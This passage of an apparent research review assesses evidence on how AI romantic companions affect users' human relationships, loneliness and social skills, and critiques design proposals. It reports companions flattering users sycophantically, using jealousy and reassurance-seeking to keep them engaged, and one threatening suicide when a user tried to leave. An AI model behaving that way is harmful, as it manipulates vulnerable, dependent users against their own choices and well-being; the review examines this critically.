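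These interviews can't show that AI romances caused the participants' progress, as Chen and Hiniker acknowledge. The participants were people willing to discuss an AI romance with a researcher, they described their own progress from memory, and there was no comparison group. The woman who made friends at college might have made them anyway, since most new students are looking for friends.

On a narrower point, Chen and Hiniker cite experimental work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees too readily, made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were right. This supports part of the deskilling argument, because apologizing is a social skill that people need. But a change in willingness after one conversation doesn't show a lasting loss of ability.

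### Loneliness and contact with people

Relief from loneliness could help a person's relationships by giving them the confidence to meet people. It could also remove their reason for doing so, since loneliness is part of what drives people to seek company.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to a chatbot after a breakup, began spending more time with her friends, and deleted the app about two months later. Another said talking to her AI companion made her feel "like I got my socialization for the day". A third said she had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that".

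In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether AI companions replace human relationships. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbot characters, and 439 of them again after an average of about 12 months. They measured how intensively participants used the chatbots, how much participants used them for companionship, and how much participants disclosed about themselves. In the second survey, they also asked how much time participants spent with others in person.

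Users who were more engaged with chatbots on any of the measures spent less time with people, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The associations are small. Users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and time with people was related to well-being with a coefficient of about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between intensity of use and well-being, through time with people, of about 0.02 standard deviations.

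Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but their coefficients suggest this is overstated. After they accounted for in-person contact, a direct association of 0.05 to 0.06 remained between chatbot engagement and lower well-being, though it was not statistically significant. Lower in-person contact accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the total association.

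The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, at the same time as later chatbot use and well-being. People might have turned to a chatbot because their friends had moved away, which would produce the same pattern. 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who did return had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not know what happened to the people who left.

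The study is more informative about how companionship develops. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the first survey used it more for companionship a year later, even after controlling for their initial companionship use. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described a companion-like relationship rose from 173 to 217. So someone who signs up for entertainment may end up with a companion, and a safeguard that covers only people who seek companionship at the start would miss them.

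In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use, with Cathy Fang as lead author. It was the largest study of chatbots and users' emotional well-being at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Knox and colleagues report that higher daily use correlated with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and conclude that intensive use can produce "the opposite of companionship".

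That conclusion goes further than the correlation allows. Randomization supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned, and people who are becoming lonelier may choose to talk to a chatbot for longer. The result is evidence against the idea that more time with a chatbot reliably cures loneliness, but it doesn't establish that the extra time caused the loneliness. Four weeks is also a short time for someone's friendships to change.

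The best way to test whether AI companions replace human relationships is a randomized trial that measures those relationships directly. Jiang and colleagues ran one in 2026 on AI companions and real-life romance. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that the trial found that, for some populations, a relationship with an AI companion takes time and energy away from relationships with people. This is better evidence of cause than either the Character.AI surveys or the interviews. It also fits Malfacini's view that effects differ between users, since the finding is for some populations.

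An earlier study reached a similar conclusion about who is most at risk. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* reports that intensive use was not inherently associated with poorer well-being, but that well-being was significantly lower among people who used the AI mainly for companionship and had small offline networks. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that average effects may hide effects on the most vulnerable users.

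### From treating an AI to treating people

The carry-over argument is that habits formed with an AI companion could carry over to relationships with people. A user could get used to giving insults and orders because a companion doesn't object to them as a friend would. Carry-over could also help, because someone who practices patience or gratitude with an AI may show more of it elsewhere.

This is the least tested of Malfacini's pathways. Zhang and colleagues measured how much time people spent with others, not how they behaved around them. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include some suggestive cases. One young man said he did most of the talking and never really asked his companion how she felt. Another would dictate what kind of conversation they were going to have, and the chatbot agreed. Neither was describing how he treated people, though, so their accounts establish only a habit with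 chatbots.

There is more evidence that expectations carry over to human relationships. One participant said that being with an AI had made him want a human partner who was "a little more obedient", although he knew this was unrealistic. Another used the chatbot Grok as a perfect model to compare people against, and thought this made him a better judge of them. Others seem to have drawn sensible lessons. A woman whose former boyfriend never listened decided she wanted someone who did, and another resolved to avoid possessive partners after her AI companion turned out to be possessive.

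A higher standard can thus lead a person to leave a bad relationship or reject a good one, depending on what they tolerated before. An interview during or soon after an AI romance is too early to determine which will happen.

### Design proposals and their costs

Malfacini proposes that AI companions prompt users to contact their friends, correct users who are rude, and give users ways to end a relationship gradually. Most of these proposals concern model behavior and product design more than usage policy. They can conflict with users' choices and with companies' revenue from engagement.

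Prompts to contact friends are the easiest to build, but users may dislike them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants spent three or four days telling a chatbot that she loved it. It kept answering that she should love someone in the real world, which hurt her, and eventually it gave in. Other users disliked being reminded that they were talking to an AI. A prompt is also little use to someone who has nobody to call, and several participants had turned to an AI for that reason.

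Products can also help more directly with human contact. Knox and colleagues mention ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people exchange calls and messages with relatives, and Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting companions join conversations between a user and their partner, family or friends. These designs seem more promising than just a reminder because they give the user something to do with another person.

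Malfacini's prompts would also be hard to time. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviors related to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's judgment, in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72), but visible harm in only 10.5% (about 12). A companion that intervened at the first sign of reliance would therefore mostly interrupt people who showed no harm. Some harm never appears in a transcript, but the gap is large. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses to recurring patterns instead of single messages, which would suit Malfacini's prompts well.

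Correcting rudeness requires more of the user. Some people value a companion because they can speak without watching their words. An insult to a chatbot has no human victim, so the justification has to be that rudeness carries over to people, the pathway with the least evidence. In role-play, an insult may also belong to a character. Nguyen and colleagues had to set aside 41 of their 155 transcripts because they consisted solely of role-play. A mild response that lets the user continue is easier to defend than a refusal to go on.

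The case for helping users leave their companions is much stronger. Knox and colleagues point out that these relationships have no natural endpoint, and that Replika users have described guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account. They don't think programming a companion to die is a simple answer, since children in the 1990s were distressed when their Tamagotchi virtual pets died. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved away, a happier ending to the relationship.

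In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker used the same 16 participants to examine how companions hold on to people. The companions ended nearly every exchange with another question, asked for reassurance and sometimes expressed jealousy. One threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. Seven participants had gone through breakups with their companions, and five later returned. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

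A companion that ends the relationship on its own initiative overrides the user's choice and could badly hurt a user who depends on it. Only this version of winding down has to overcome the objection about autonomy, because when a companion accepts a goodbye, the user has already decided to leave. The two versions therefore need separate justifications.

Knox and colleagues' distinction between a person's conflicting wishes is useful for the other proposals. A person may want a cigarette now and also want to stop smoking, and a product that supplies every cigarette serves only the first wish. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants put her phone in a drawer so she could study without texting her AI companion, and said she would have liked help managing her use. If users can set limits in advance, prompts to stop or to call a friend follow from their own decisions. Setting limits works less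 well for people who don't see a problem, and they may include some of those most affected.

User-set limits don't change how a company earns money. If it relies on messages or subscriptions, it loses revenue when a companion successfully sends a user back to their friends. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) warn that models optimized for short-term appeal may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection, and that features that are engaging at first could undermine long-term well-being. In one of Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a woman said that arguments with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to make up with him.

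It is harder to show that companies intend this. Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as designed to hold on to users, but their evidence covers only how the companions behaved. Another user had written the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a possessive man from a novel, so the threat may have come more from the character's description than from the company's business strategy. Whatever caused a particular message, companies still have a commercial reason to leave such behavior alone when it keeps people subscribed.

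### How later researchers use the paper

Later papers mostly cite Malfacini for the risks she describes. As a possible explanation for their results, Zhang and colleagues cite her and suggest that constant, tailored attention could change what people expect of relationships and make human give-and-take seem like too much effort, though they did not measure expectations. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker list her among researchers who have raised concerns about companions and called for more study. Their paper on social skills, which comes closest to testing her upskilling argument, doesn't cite her.

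Knox and colleagues discuss the article under the heading of empirical studies, which could mislead a reader about what kind of paper it is. They take from it Malfacini's reading of other people's evidence and her call for research on differences between users.

Nguyen and colleagues rely more heavily on Malfacini's paper. They cite it for the claim that unhealthy dependence can promote unrealistic expectations. They also cite it, together with a New York Times article about one journalist's AI friends, when they say researchers have "observed" withdrawal from human relationships. Malfacini's paper is conceptual and adds no new observations, so the studies she drew on, or the newer trials, are better evidence for that claim.
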